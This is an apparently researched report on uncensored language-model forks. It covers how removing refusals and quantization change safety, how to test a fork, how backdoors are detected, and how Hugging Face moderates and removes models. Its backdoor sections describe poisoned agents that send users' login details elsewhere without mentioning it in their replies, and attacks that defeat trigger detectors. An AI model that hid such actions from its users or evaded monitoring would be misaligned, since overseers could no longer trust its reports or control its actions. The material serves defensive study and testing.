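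Ma and colleagues also tried to identify dangerous models before merging them. For each base model, they compared the original weights with those of an abliterated version to find which directions in the weights affected refusal. About 99% of the changes in another abliterated fork lay along those directions, compared with about 0.1% for the mathematics fine-tune. Removing the changes along those directions cut the harmful-answer rate of an uncensored Qwen merge from 46% to 18% without making it worse at mathematics.

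This check missed a Qwen fork whose maker had removed its refusals through further training. Only about 0.1% of that fork's changes lay along the suspicious directions, yet merging it raised the harmful-answer rate from 20% to 47%. Greyfox also used training, so the check might well miss Evenfall's uncensored parent too. Plotmill would do better to test that parent's answers directly.

### What quantization changes

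Quantization results also differ between studies, partly because "4-bit" covers several ways of rounding the weights. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to 7 billion weights across several formats. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate for any model in each format, as scored by an AI judge.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
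|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |

The first six are GGUF formats, from about eight bits per weight down to about two. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round the weights. On Kadadekar's main measure of refusal, seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies lost between 12 and 68 points, while their measured writing quality stayed about the same or improved. For one small Llama model, GPTQ raised the quality score by 8.5 points and cut refusals by 68.2 points, so a redistributor who checked only writing quality would have approved it.

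A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, so these large losses probably aren't due to errors particular to one judge. Kadadekar still doesn't consider Q4_K_M safe for every model, because one of the six copies in that format failed the wider safety checks.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the cause of such changes in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. The overall rate of harmful answers did not clearly change in any of the 8-bit copies, but the answer's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. Comparing a few answers from two copies could therefore show differences even when the overall rate is the same.

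Two standard 4-bit copies changed in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the beginning of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it hadn't simply become better at recognising harmful requests. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear change.

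Kaya then tested whether any small disturbance to the weights would have the same effect. The quantized model uses $W+E$, where $W$ is the original set of weights and $E$ is the rounding error. A mirror-image model uses $W-E$, so a weight of 0.087 that rounding lowers to 0.08 becomes 0.094. For both models, the mirror image shifted the results in the opposite direction, though neither shift was clear on its own. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero.

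The pattern of rounding therefore matters more than the number of bits. Kaya found no clear change in either model with Q4_K_M, the format of the Evenfall file. Kaya also found that AWQ didn't clearly change how often Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks, whereas Kadadekar found that the refusal rate of an AWQ copy of the same model fell by 22.7 points. The two researchers used different tests and may not have tested the same file, so a user can't tell what to expect from the format's name alone.

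Kaya recommends 8-bit copies for people with enough memory and suggests comparing each 4-bit copy with its original. That advice is sensible, but the comparison requires a machine that can run the original, and many people choose a quantized copy because they don't have one. A redistributor could run the comparison once and publish the results.

Users can also weaken refusals through their own settings. Programs that run language models keep a working memory of the conversation, called the KV cache, and some can compress it. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests normally and 73.1% with a 4-bit cache. With a 2-bit cache, the same model file refused only 13.4%.

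### Untested models and combinations

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Han and Takahashi tested only four forks with 27 billion weights, Ma and colleagues tested nothing larger than 14 billion, and Kadadekar nothing larger than 7 billion. People who want to run far larger models themselves have more reason to compress them severely. Results from a 1-billion-weight Llama model are a poor guide to what two-bit quantization would do to GLM-5.3.

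These studies also mostly tested one change at a time. Evenfall has been through a fine-tune, a merge and a conversion to Q4_K_M, and each step could affect how the model responds to the next. Quantization might have little effect on the laboratory's original but a larger one on a merge whose refusals are already weak. To find out, someone would need to give Tarn, greyfox's fork, the full-size merge and the final GGUF file the same fixed and adaptive prompts, along with harmless requests that a safe model should answer.

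## What can a user's own tests show?

A small organisation can find out with a few days of testing whether a fork handles the organisation's tasks well and refuses roughly when it should. These tests can't rule out hidden behaviour that their prompts don't trigger, and the tools that search for such behaviour still miss some of it. Before testing, the organisation also needs to know that the file is safe to open.

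### Check the file before loading it

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as a program loads the model, from malicious behaviour that an attacker trained into the weights. File scanners and safer file formats address the malicious code, but they don't show how the model will answer.

Most of the danger comes from Pickle, an older format that stores a model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it. An attacker can add instructions that run a program on the user's computer. Safetensors and GGUF files hold only data, so they are much safer to load. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories that appeared on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%).

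Hugging Face scans Pickle files, but its labels can be hard to interpret. Of 9,544 Pickle files, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", while the other 685 had no valid result. In a separate test, PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that individual scanners on the hub missed some malicious files. The hub shows the most severe label from any of its scanners, so one scanner can catch a file that another misses.

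A user can also run a scanner. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three free ones on 135 artificial cases. ModelScan was right whenever it reached a verdict, but it reached one in only 49.6% of cases. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious cases but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. A scan that gives no warning may not have finished, so it is worth checking that it did.

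It is simpler to choose a fork that comes as safetensors or GGUF and download only the files needed to run it. A repository can also contain scripts and programs, which a safe weight format does not make safe.

### A side-by-side test

Suppose a school is considering a fork of Tarn-8B-Instruct that someone has tuned for tutoring. It could give the fork and the laboratory's official model the same prompts and keep four separate scores:

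| Score | Example prompt | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A request for help stealing a classmate's password | The model gives useful help |
| Needless refusal | A question about how poison gas affected soldiers in 1915 | The model refuses or avoids the question |
| Accuracy | A mathematics problem with a known answer | The answer is wrong |
| The real task | A pupil's essay that needs feedback | A teacher judges the feedback unusable |

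A single combined score could hide a serious problem, because better mathematics could offset worse safety in an average.

The two models need the same software, precision, chat template, system prompt and temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Fafuła got misleading results from mismatched quantization tools and then from an outdated template. If the fork comes with its own template, the school should also test it with that template, since pupils would normally get it too.

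Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the school should run every prompt at least three times. With 300 prompts for each score, two models and three runs, it would collect 7,200 answers. At ten seconds each, that would take one machine 20 hours.

Another AI model can do most of the scoring, but people need to check a sample that includes both passes and failures, without knowing which model wrote each answer. AI judges vary widely in quality. Sokhansanj's judge almost always matched his own labels, while the three judges Han and Takahashi used often disagreed with one another. If the checkers overturn many labels, the school should fix the scoring instructions and score every answer again.

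Using the same prompts for both models also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the official model complies with 30 of the 300 harmful requests in one run and the fork complies with 40. If the school had used different prompts for each model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

If both models received the same prompts, the school can look at only the requests on which they differed. Suppose the fork complied with 14 requests that the official model refused, and the official model complied with 4 that the fork refused. If the models were equally safe, those 18 requests should split like coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would happen only about 3% of the time, so the fork is probably less safe.

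The school should decide before the test how large a drop it would accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to excuse whatever result it gets.

### How much a clean result proves

If the fork refuses all 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce 300 successes in a row at least 5% of the time is the solution to:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.01$$

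The school can therefore be 95% confident that the fork fails on no more than about 1% of such requests. If pupils made 200 similar requests a year, a 1% failure rate would still mean about two harmful answers.

This calculation is valid only if the prompts are independent and resemble what pupils will really ask. Thirty requests reworded ten times each are not 300 independent tests. A perfect score on direct requests in English is also little evidence of how the model will handle other languages, long conversations or attempts to get round its refusals. One of Ma and colleagues' merges refused nearly every ordinary harmful request but often failed to refuse requests that used known jailbreak wordings.

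Rare triggers are much harder to find. If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, the chance that 10,000 random prompts include it is:

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

The school would miss the trigger 99% of the time. It would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of finding it, and an attacker could easily choose a rarer trigger.

A backdoor sometimes activates without its trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built backdoored agents, models that can take actions such as running commands. The agents worked normally until a particular condition appeared, then also sent the user's login details elsewhere. Without that condition, they took the malicious action in up to 0.6% of conversations at temperature zero, and in 2% to 4% at a very high temperature. A user who monitored the agents' actions closely enough might notice the malicious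 one.

Other backdoors stay hidden. *TARE* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor always worked when triggered and found no sign of it in 300,000 samples generated without the trigger. The highest temperature in that test was 1.3, while the agents in *SilentCall* leaked most at 2.0, so temperature may explain part of the difference. The researchers in both studies knew exactly which behaviour to look for, which a school wouldn't.

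### Why published refusal rates don't compare

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores change for reasons that most people would ignore. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets, after removing anything related to safety. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including some extra experiments, they tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests.

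In the most extreme case, Llama models trained with the same data, settings and amount of training complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. The makers of two such forks could honestly publish identical descriptions of their training.

The scores also changed when Fraser and colleagues tested one checkpoint several times, and the fine-tuned models usually varied more than the originals. One model criticised a user for requesting abuse aimed at Asian students, then wrote the abuse when given the same request again. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for the Llama forks but made no clear difference for the Mistral ones. The ranges for the Llama forks overlapped, so a researcher who had trained only one could have reached the opposite conclusion.

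The training answers also mattered. When the researchers replaced the human-written answers in the datasets with answers from the Llama model itself, the resulting forks complied with far fewer unsafe requests. A maker who discloses only the training questions therefore leaves out information that matters for safety.

One weakness of the study is that the models were small. Another is that Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained versions, so some of the increase in harmful answers after fine-tuning may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. The differences between seeds are still good evidence that a single training run can give a misleading result.

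Fork makers choose their own prompts, judge, system prompt and temperature, so their tests differ in much more than the random seed. Even published benchmarks have used temperatures as different as 0.01 and 1.0. The word "complied" can also cover very different answers. When someone asked for insults to use against a relative, the judge in the study counted both one fork's harmless remark about the economy and another's list of abuse as compliance.

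Small tests also give imprecise refusal rates. Audnai reports that its GLM-5.3 fork refused 7.5% of harmful requests. If that was 3 of 40 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 20%. If it was 75 of 1,000, the range would be about 6% to 9%. If another maker reported 4%, that wouldn't show that its fork refuses less, because the two makers may have tested quite different requests. To rank the forks, someone has to run both through the same test.

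### What ordinary tests miss

A test result applies only to the exact file tested. Egashira, Staab and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that a GGUF file can misbehave even when its full-precision original looks harmless. The school should test the file it plans to install, and test again if it switches to a different file.

Standard benchmarks are poor at finding backdoors because they measure average behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their poisoned agents with clean agents trained the same way but without the malicious examples. Both scored similarly on ordinary tests, and four benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and needless refusal didn't reliably distinguish them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger poisoned agent scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart.

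Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about TruthfulQA in *ToxScreen*. They made roughly 800 backdoored models. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean fine-tunes, but scores on TruthfulQA alone moved by up to 10%. They suggest treating an unusual score as a possible sign of tampering.

That advice is hard to apply to uncensored forks. In the Swiss court study, openly removing a model's refusals also lowered its truthfulness score, so a drop in someone else's fork could come from removing refusals rather than from malicious tampering. A normal score wouldn't show that a fork is safe either, given the result for Pallakonda and colleagues' larger agent.

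### Searching for hidden triggers

Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for backdoors directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs with different settings. Some may repeat training examples, including the trigger.
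2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. With a trigger present, the model tends to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes more predictable and less like its usual one.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

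The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of the 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because the calculation used for the school's 300 prompts shows that the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The researchers also planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models have, and the triggers were fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scanner may not find triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to be harder to detect. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

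The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what it does. Models respond to countless harmless instructions, such as a request to answer in Spanish, and a search for anything that changes their behaviour would find them all. Microsoft's scanner partly overcomes this problem, because it can find suspicious phrases even when its user doesn't know the backdoor's purpose. But in the final step for the insecure-code models, the researchers used a tool that measures security flaws in code, so a user looking only for strange sentences could have missed those backdoors.

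Hughes and colleagues assume that the person checking the model knows which behaviour to worry about. They tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger and ranked each by how often it caused that behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Their search was easier than a real one would be, because they put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted each candidate in the right place. Someone checking a stranger's fork wouldn't know the trigger, and if it was several words long, they couldn't be sure their list included it.

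Some of the models were also so easy to manipulate that almost any token caused the unwanted behaviour. In one case, 97% of the random tokens did, so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. An uncensored fork would create a similar problem. It already complies with harmful requests, so searching for phrases that make it comply would reveal little. The user would have to look for other behaviour, such as writing insecure code or stealing data.

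A third approach is to examine the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly a fork's changes act on each token in its vocabulary, then compares the result with those from several ordinary fine-tunes of the same base. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

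That test used two small models, older or simpler than most people would choose today. The method also needs the correct base model and some clean fine-tunes. Khilar also showed that attackers who know how the method works can defeat it. Against the two most effective attacks, it found none of the triggers in 24 models.

A test can help an investigator even if it finds only a partial lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with a second model to find phrases that may point to hidden behavior. For one known backdoor with a trigger about deployment, the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could have used them to decide where to look next.

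Some limits may also remain even as scanners improve. Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they don't show that someone who fine-tunes a language model in the usual way could hide a backdoor equally well.

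Few users will run any of these tools. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) presents another scanner, which combines several kinds of evidence, and notes that people don't necessarily check a model's weights for malicious behaviour before using it. A school without a specialist could ask an outside one to scan its chosen fork, but a clean scan would only make malicious behaviour seem less likely, not rule it out.

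### Limit what the model can do

If tests leave doubts about a fork, a user can still reduce the damage it could cause. A novelist, for example, can run it on a laptop with no internet connection and give it no access to her other files. If the fork has a backdoor, it might write something strange or offensive, but it can't send her manuscript to anyone.

An agent needs tighter limits because it can act before anyone reads its answer. A small business using an agent to check invoices could give it a separate account that can read them but can't make payments, change files or contact unfamiliar websites. A person could approve any action that would be hard to undo.

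Reading the agent's own account of what it did isn't enough. In Pallakonda and colleagues' tests with the temperature at zero, the poisoned agents never mentioned the theft in their replies. The researchers therefore built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every action before it happens, and a language model checks the most suspicious ones against the user's request.

The recommended version of the monitor caught every theft in the test and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate actions. An agent that took 500 legitimate actions a day would have about nine of them blocked by mistake. The monitor added about half a second per action on average. Every theft in the test used the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would handle other attacks. Strict permissions are more dependable because they don't require the monitor to recognise an attack.

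Restricting a fork's permissions helps much less when the harm is in the answer itself. A fork with no internet access can still give a pupil dangerous advice, and a programmer can copy its insecure code into a product. A school whose tests were inconclusive could let teachers use the fork to draft exercises and keep it away from pupils.

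## What does hub moderation do, and does removal work?

Hugging Face prohibits several kinds of harmful model but enforces its rules unevenly. Copies of a removed model often survive elsewhere, so removal seldom makes the model unavailable. It can still make the model harder to find, which may deter people who wouldn't make their own. The public evidence doesn't show how much misuse this prevents.

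### What Hugging Face prohibits

Consent has been central to Hugging Face's content policy since 2023. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face staff explain that they care about consent both to what users see and to how content represents people's identities. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces part of the current policy in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. That part restricts hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, the publication of private information, sexual content created without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors.

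The security rules matter more for uncensored language models. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The same list also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code.

The word "designed" makes the maker's purpose important, and staff can usually judge that purpose only from the fork's name, model card and any published training data. Someone who wants to keep a hacking fork online therefore has a reason to describe it vaguely.

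A clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* also lets staff act against content outside the listed categories as machine learning develops. Staff can then respond to a new kind of fork without rewriting the policy first, but people who make forks can't predict what staff will decide.

Hugging Face requires all account holders to reduce the risk that people will use their uploads to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. It introduced this rule in response to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which was concerned about the company's compliance because Australians had used models downloaded from model-hosting sites to create child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face must enforce the rule when it learns of a breach or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands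 of Australians blocked by government*.

The wording in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* requires "appropriate steps" before upload. Abliteration aims to remove all of a model's refusals, including those on child abuse and terrorism, so this duty could apply to many uncensored forks. How many depends on what Hugging Face accepts as an appropriate step. A maker and a regulator could plausibly disagree about whether a warning and an access form are enough.

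### How a complaint works

Anyone can report a repository from a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report opens a public discussion, where the owner can respond. Staff consider each case separately, and Hugging Face lists options such as keeping a model out of the trending tab, asking the owner to make it private, and gating it so that people must accept conditions before downloading it.

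Staff can also remove the model or suspend the owner's account. An owner who disagrees can email the company's legal team or take the dispute to a certified outside body, as ConductAtlas explains.

Public reports make the process more open and give the maker a chance to correct a mistake. But anyone who wants the model can also see that it may soon be removed. Giving more notice is fairer to makers but gives other people more time to save copies.

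### How other sites draw the line

GitHub hosts the code for many applications that use uncensored forks. It doesn't allow projects that encourage people to use AI tools for terrorist propaganda, sexual material involving minors or nonconsensual sexual images. Staff look at how someone has configured and marketed a project, according to GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*.

GitHub is more permissive about security research. *Active malware or exploits* explicitly allows material that could help both attackers and defenders, and GitHub assumes that people who publish it mean well. If abuse of an item becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict that item to disrupt an attack in progress. A similar rule for forks would protect security teams until there was evidence of serious abuse, but it would be harder to apply because a hub can't see what people do with a model on their own machines.

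Civitai, a hub used mainly for image models, adopted a simpler rule in 2025 when it banned all models of real people. Staff can often tell whether a model breaks that rule from its name and sample pictures, without guessing the maker's intentions. An equivalent rule for language models would ban every fork whose maker had removed its refusals, whatever the reason.

Ollama's registry openly lists abliterated models, and users could still download those copies with one command after a takedown on Hugging Face. Many applications get their models through Ollama, so restrictions on Hugging Face alone would leave an important distribution channel open.

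### What Hugging Face has removed

Hugging Face's decisions have been hard to predict for years. In 2023, it removed a singing model of Xi Jinping but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

In July 2025 the AI news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, some of them teenagers. Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, according to an update to Transformer's article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Because Hugging Face had the links, trouble finding the models can't explain why some remained.

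In the clearest case for language models, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the phrase "abliterated for offensive cyber" from the account Audnai in early October 2026. In November, Stokel-Walker found that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, with the same name minus the words about offensive hacking. Users had to accept conditions to get its files. The names don't show whether the two forks had the same weights, but if they did, the takedown left the same model available under a name that didn't mention hacking.

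Other accounts' forks also stayed up. The makers of one GLM-5.3 fork described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). The fork appears to fall under the policy's ban on content designed for such purposes. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

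The company may have had a good reason, such as having received a complaint about only one fork or still being in the middle of reviewing the rest. But makers can't learn what is allowed from a single unexplained removal, and outsiders can't tell whether staff applied the rule or just reacted to a conspicuous name.

The supply of uncensored forks has grown despite these rules. NPR reported that by May 2026 Hugging Face had about ten times as many abliterated models as in 2024. This growth shows that the rules deter few people from publishing such models, but it doesn't prove poor enforcement, since most of the models may not break the rules.

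### The audit of image-editing tools

The most systematic evidence about moderation on Hugging Face concerns Spaces, which are demos that run in a browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin studied them in three ways for AI Forensics, including the week-long experiment in which they recorded what people typed into image-editing Spaces that never produced an image.

They also tested the models behind nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and plainly asked it to undress her, without trying to bypass any safeguards. Seven of the nine complied. The sample is small and each model got only one request, but these were among the first tools a visitor would find.

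The third part covered up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. The language model GLM-5.2 reviewed the code of those that produced images or video. It found a check on the finished output in 3% of them, and no checks on users' prompts or uploaded pictures. The output checks usually relied on a standard filter that blocks explicit images.

The 3% figure may be slightly wrong, because GLM-5.2 could have misread some of the code. It also covers only safeguards that a Space's author added, not a model's training to refuse sexual requests or a filter on another company's server. Even so, the test of nine models suggests that such hidden safeguards were often absent or ineffective.

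The recorded requests show that people wanted these tools for abuse, but not how many people did. Of the 1,081 requests collected, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those, or about 53, targeted a minor. To protect privacy, the study didn't record accounts or IP addresses, so one person could have sent many requests. Someone who got an error message might also have reworded the request and tried again. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of users who wanted sexual images.

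Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that it wasn't technically possible to filter every prompt or scan every output across the platform. Both replies appear in a letter to the company from Senator Margaret Hassan, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many of these tools it had identified and how many it had removed.

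*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online. The European Union was already preparing its ban on nudification apps, but *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the concern that a ban on apps would miss tools hosted on sites like Hugging Face.

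Hugging Face can find the worst tools without reading every prompt. The prototype from Bouchaud and Semenzin tests what an app can produce, and a hub could run something similar when someone publishes or updates a Space. It would probably flag many general photo editors as well as tools made for abuse. The hub could ask the developers of those editors to add a filter instead of removing the apps.

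A hub could test language models in a similar way by giving each new fork a fixed set of harmful requests. The test would identify many uncensored forks, even those with vague names. But it wouldn't show what a fork was designed for, so staff would still have to decide whether a high compliance rate was a reason to act.

### Where Civitai's banned models went

Civitai's ban on models of real people gives the best evidence of what happens after a large removal. The site announced the ban in May 2025, after pressure from payment processors. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had studied the sharing of deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face. The ban would remove all 35,000 deepfake models in that study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*.

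Users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would have to change. Civitai then gave the original uploaders a short time before removing their models. The archivists downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000.

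The 5,000 models the archivists saved are about one in seven of the 35,000, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same models. The rest could have disappeared from public view, moved to another site or survived on private computers. The archivists may have saved the most popular models first, so the 5,000 could account for much more than a seventh of the use.

The migration shows how much difference a warning can make, and how limited a rule on one hub is when another large hub will host the same files. If Hugging Face had blocked the uploads, the archivists would have needed another host, perhaps one with fewer visitors. Neither the 35,000 figure nor the 5,000 figure measures how many people were making deepfakes before and after the ban.

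Removal may work differently for language models than for image models. Many shared image models are small add-ons, so a few volunteers can archive thousands of them, while a full copy of a very large language model takes far more storage. But small forks like Evenfall fit on a laptop, and anyone who has downloaded one can upload it again under another name.

### Is removal futile?

Several facts support the view that removal is futile. Most uncensored originals have compressed copies that survive if the original disappears. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models in their sample on at least one other hub. Heretic also lets someone quickly make a replacement for a small model, so whether an archive exists hardly matters.

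The same figures can support the opposite view. For two-thirds of the models, Lin and colleagues found no copy on the five other hubs they checked. If Hugging Face removed one of those models along with its copies, many people would have no obvious place to get it. Someone could upload it again, but only if they had kept the file and cared enough to do so.

The copies are also concentrated. Three redistributors made about half of those that 10a Labs counted, so a hub could reach about 4,200 files by acting against three accounts. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) similarly found that a few models produced a disproportionate share of explicit AI video, and that a few platforms, including Civitai, distributed most of those models' variants. If people depend on a few sources, rules for those sources could affect much of the use.

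| Action by Hugging Face | What would disappear | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one uncensored original | The maker's own page and files | 2.4 compressed copies on average |
| Remove the three redistributors' copies of uncensored forks | About 4,200 files | All 3,471 originals and about 3,960 other copies |
| Close the three redistributors' accounts | The same 4,200 files and tens of thousands of other models | The same originals and other copies |

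Closing the accounts would be a crude remedy, because uncensored forks make up only about 1.4% of RichardErkhov's collection and removing all of it would inconvenience many people who never wanted an uncensored model. The hub could instead require redistributors to skip any fork it had removed. Since mradermacher's service is partly automated, a shared list of banned files might be enough to stop it copying them.

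Other people could take over the repackaging, since more than a thousand accounts already repackage uncensored models and converting a small model isn't hard. Some models are also available from several redistributors, so removing one copy may make no difference to users. Sokhansanj found that a few publishers received most of the downloads, which suggests that a hub would have more effect by starting with the most-downloaded files than with the accounts that upload most.

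### Availability and ease of access

The two sides are partly judging takedowns by different aims. A takedown fails completely if the aim is to ensure that nobody can get a fork, but it may still make the fork less convenient to get, which is the other aim.

In an invented example, 1,000 people download a fork each month. Of these, 900 are just curious, and 100 have a firm purpose, such as a crime or an authorised security test. After a takedown, 300 of the curious people and 95 of those with a firm purpose find another copy. Monthly downloads fall from 1,000 to 395, even though the same weights are still available.

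Whether this reduces harm depends on who gave up. If everyone planning a crime was in the determined group, the takedown stopped only about 5% of them. If some of the curious people would have harmed someone on impulse, it prevented more. The requests AI Forensics recorded suggest impulsive misuse is a serious possibility for image tools, which give a result after one click. A complicated fraud or cyberattack usually takes more persistence, and someone willing to spend weeks on one would probably spend an afternoon looking for a model.

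The effect of a takedown also depends on the model's size. Removing a small abliterated Llama achieves little if a beginner can make another with Heretic. Fewer people could replace an abliterated GLM-5.3, because the equipment is expensive. But many of those who wanted it would probably use a company's hosted version anyway, so that company's rules may matter as much as the hub's.

Lowering a fork's visibility is a milder way to reduce casual use. Someone browsing the trending models wouldn't come across the fork, but a novelist who knows its name could still find it. Gating is stricter because it requires users to accept conditions, but people can accept them dishonestly, and anyone who gets the files can still publish them elsewhere.

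### The cost to lawful users

Removing a fork makes it less convenient for everyone to get, and a hub usually can't tell whether a visitor is a criminal or a court translator. The Swiss court researchers could make their own abliterated model, but a small legal office might depend on a ready-made one. A takedown most affects people with little technical skill, whether they want the fork for lawful or harmful purposes.

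Security defenders have a reason to want models that refuse less. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, praised the Chinese model Kimi K3 for fixing 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. The claim came from one developer, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Kimi K3 is an original model, not an uncensored fork, which suggests that some defenders can get the help they need from an original model with fewer restrictions.

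A narrow rule would limit the drawbacks of removal. Fewer than 4% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues counted mentioned offensive cybersecurity. A ban on forks marketed for criminal hacking would probably affect even fewer, because some of the models that mention it may be meant for authorised testing. But the ban would miss equally capable forks with vaguer descriptions.

The case for removal is strongest when a model has almost no lawful use, such as one built to make fake nude images of a particular person. It is much weaker for general uncensored forks. For those, a hub could reasonably limit promotion, require accurate labels, and remove only forks whose makers advertise a prohibited purpose. This policy would leave many risky models online, but it would be easier to apply consistently than current practice.

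### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia has announced that it will acquire Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker doesn't say whether the deal has closed, but he thinks it makes the question of how Hugging Face applies its policy more pressing.

Nvidia sells chips, which gives it a reason to keep the hub open to as many models as possible, and Huang has publicly defended open weights. Nvidia also has more money for moderation than Hugging Face did, and more to lose if governments decide its hub is helping criminals. Its first decisions about borderline forks will show its intentions better than any general commitment to openness.

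### Data that could settle the dispute

To find out whether removal works, researchers need to count downloads before and after it, both on the hub that acted and elsewhere. They could then calculate how much of the lost activity had simply moved:

$$D=\frac{\text{extra downloads elsewhere}}{\text{downloads lost on the original hub}}$$

Suppose a takedown reduces a fork's downloads on Hugging Face by 900 a week, while its downloads on other hubs rise by 180. Then $D$ is 180/900, or 0.2, so about a fifth of the downloads moved. A value near 1 would support the view that removal is futile, and a value near 0 would suggest that most people gave up.

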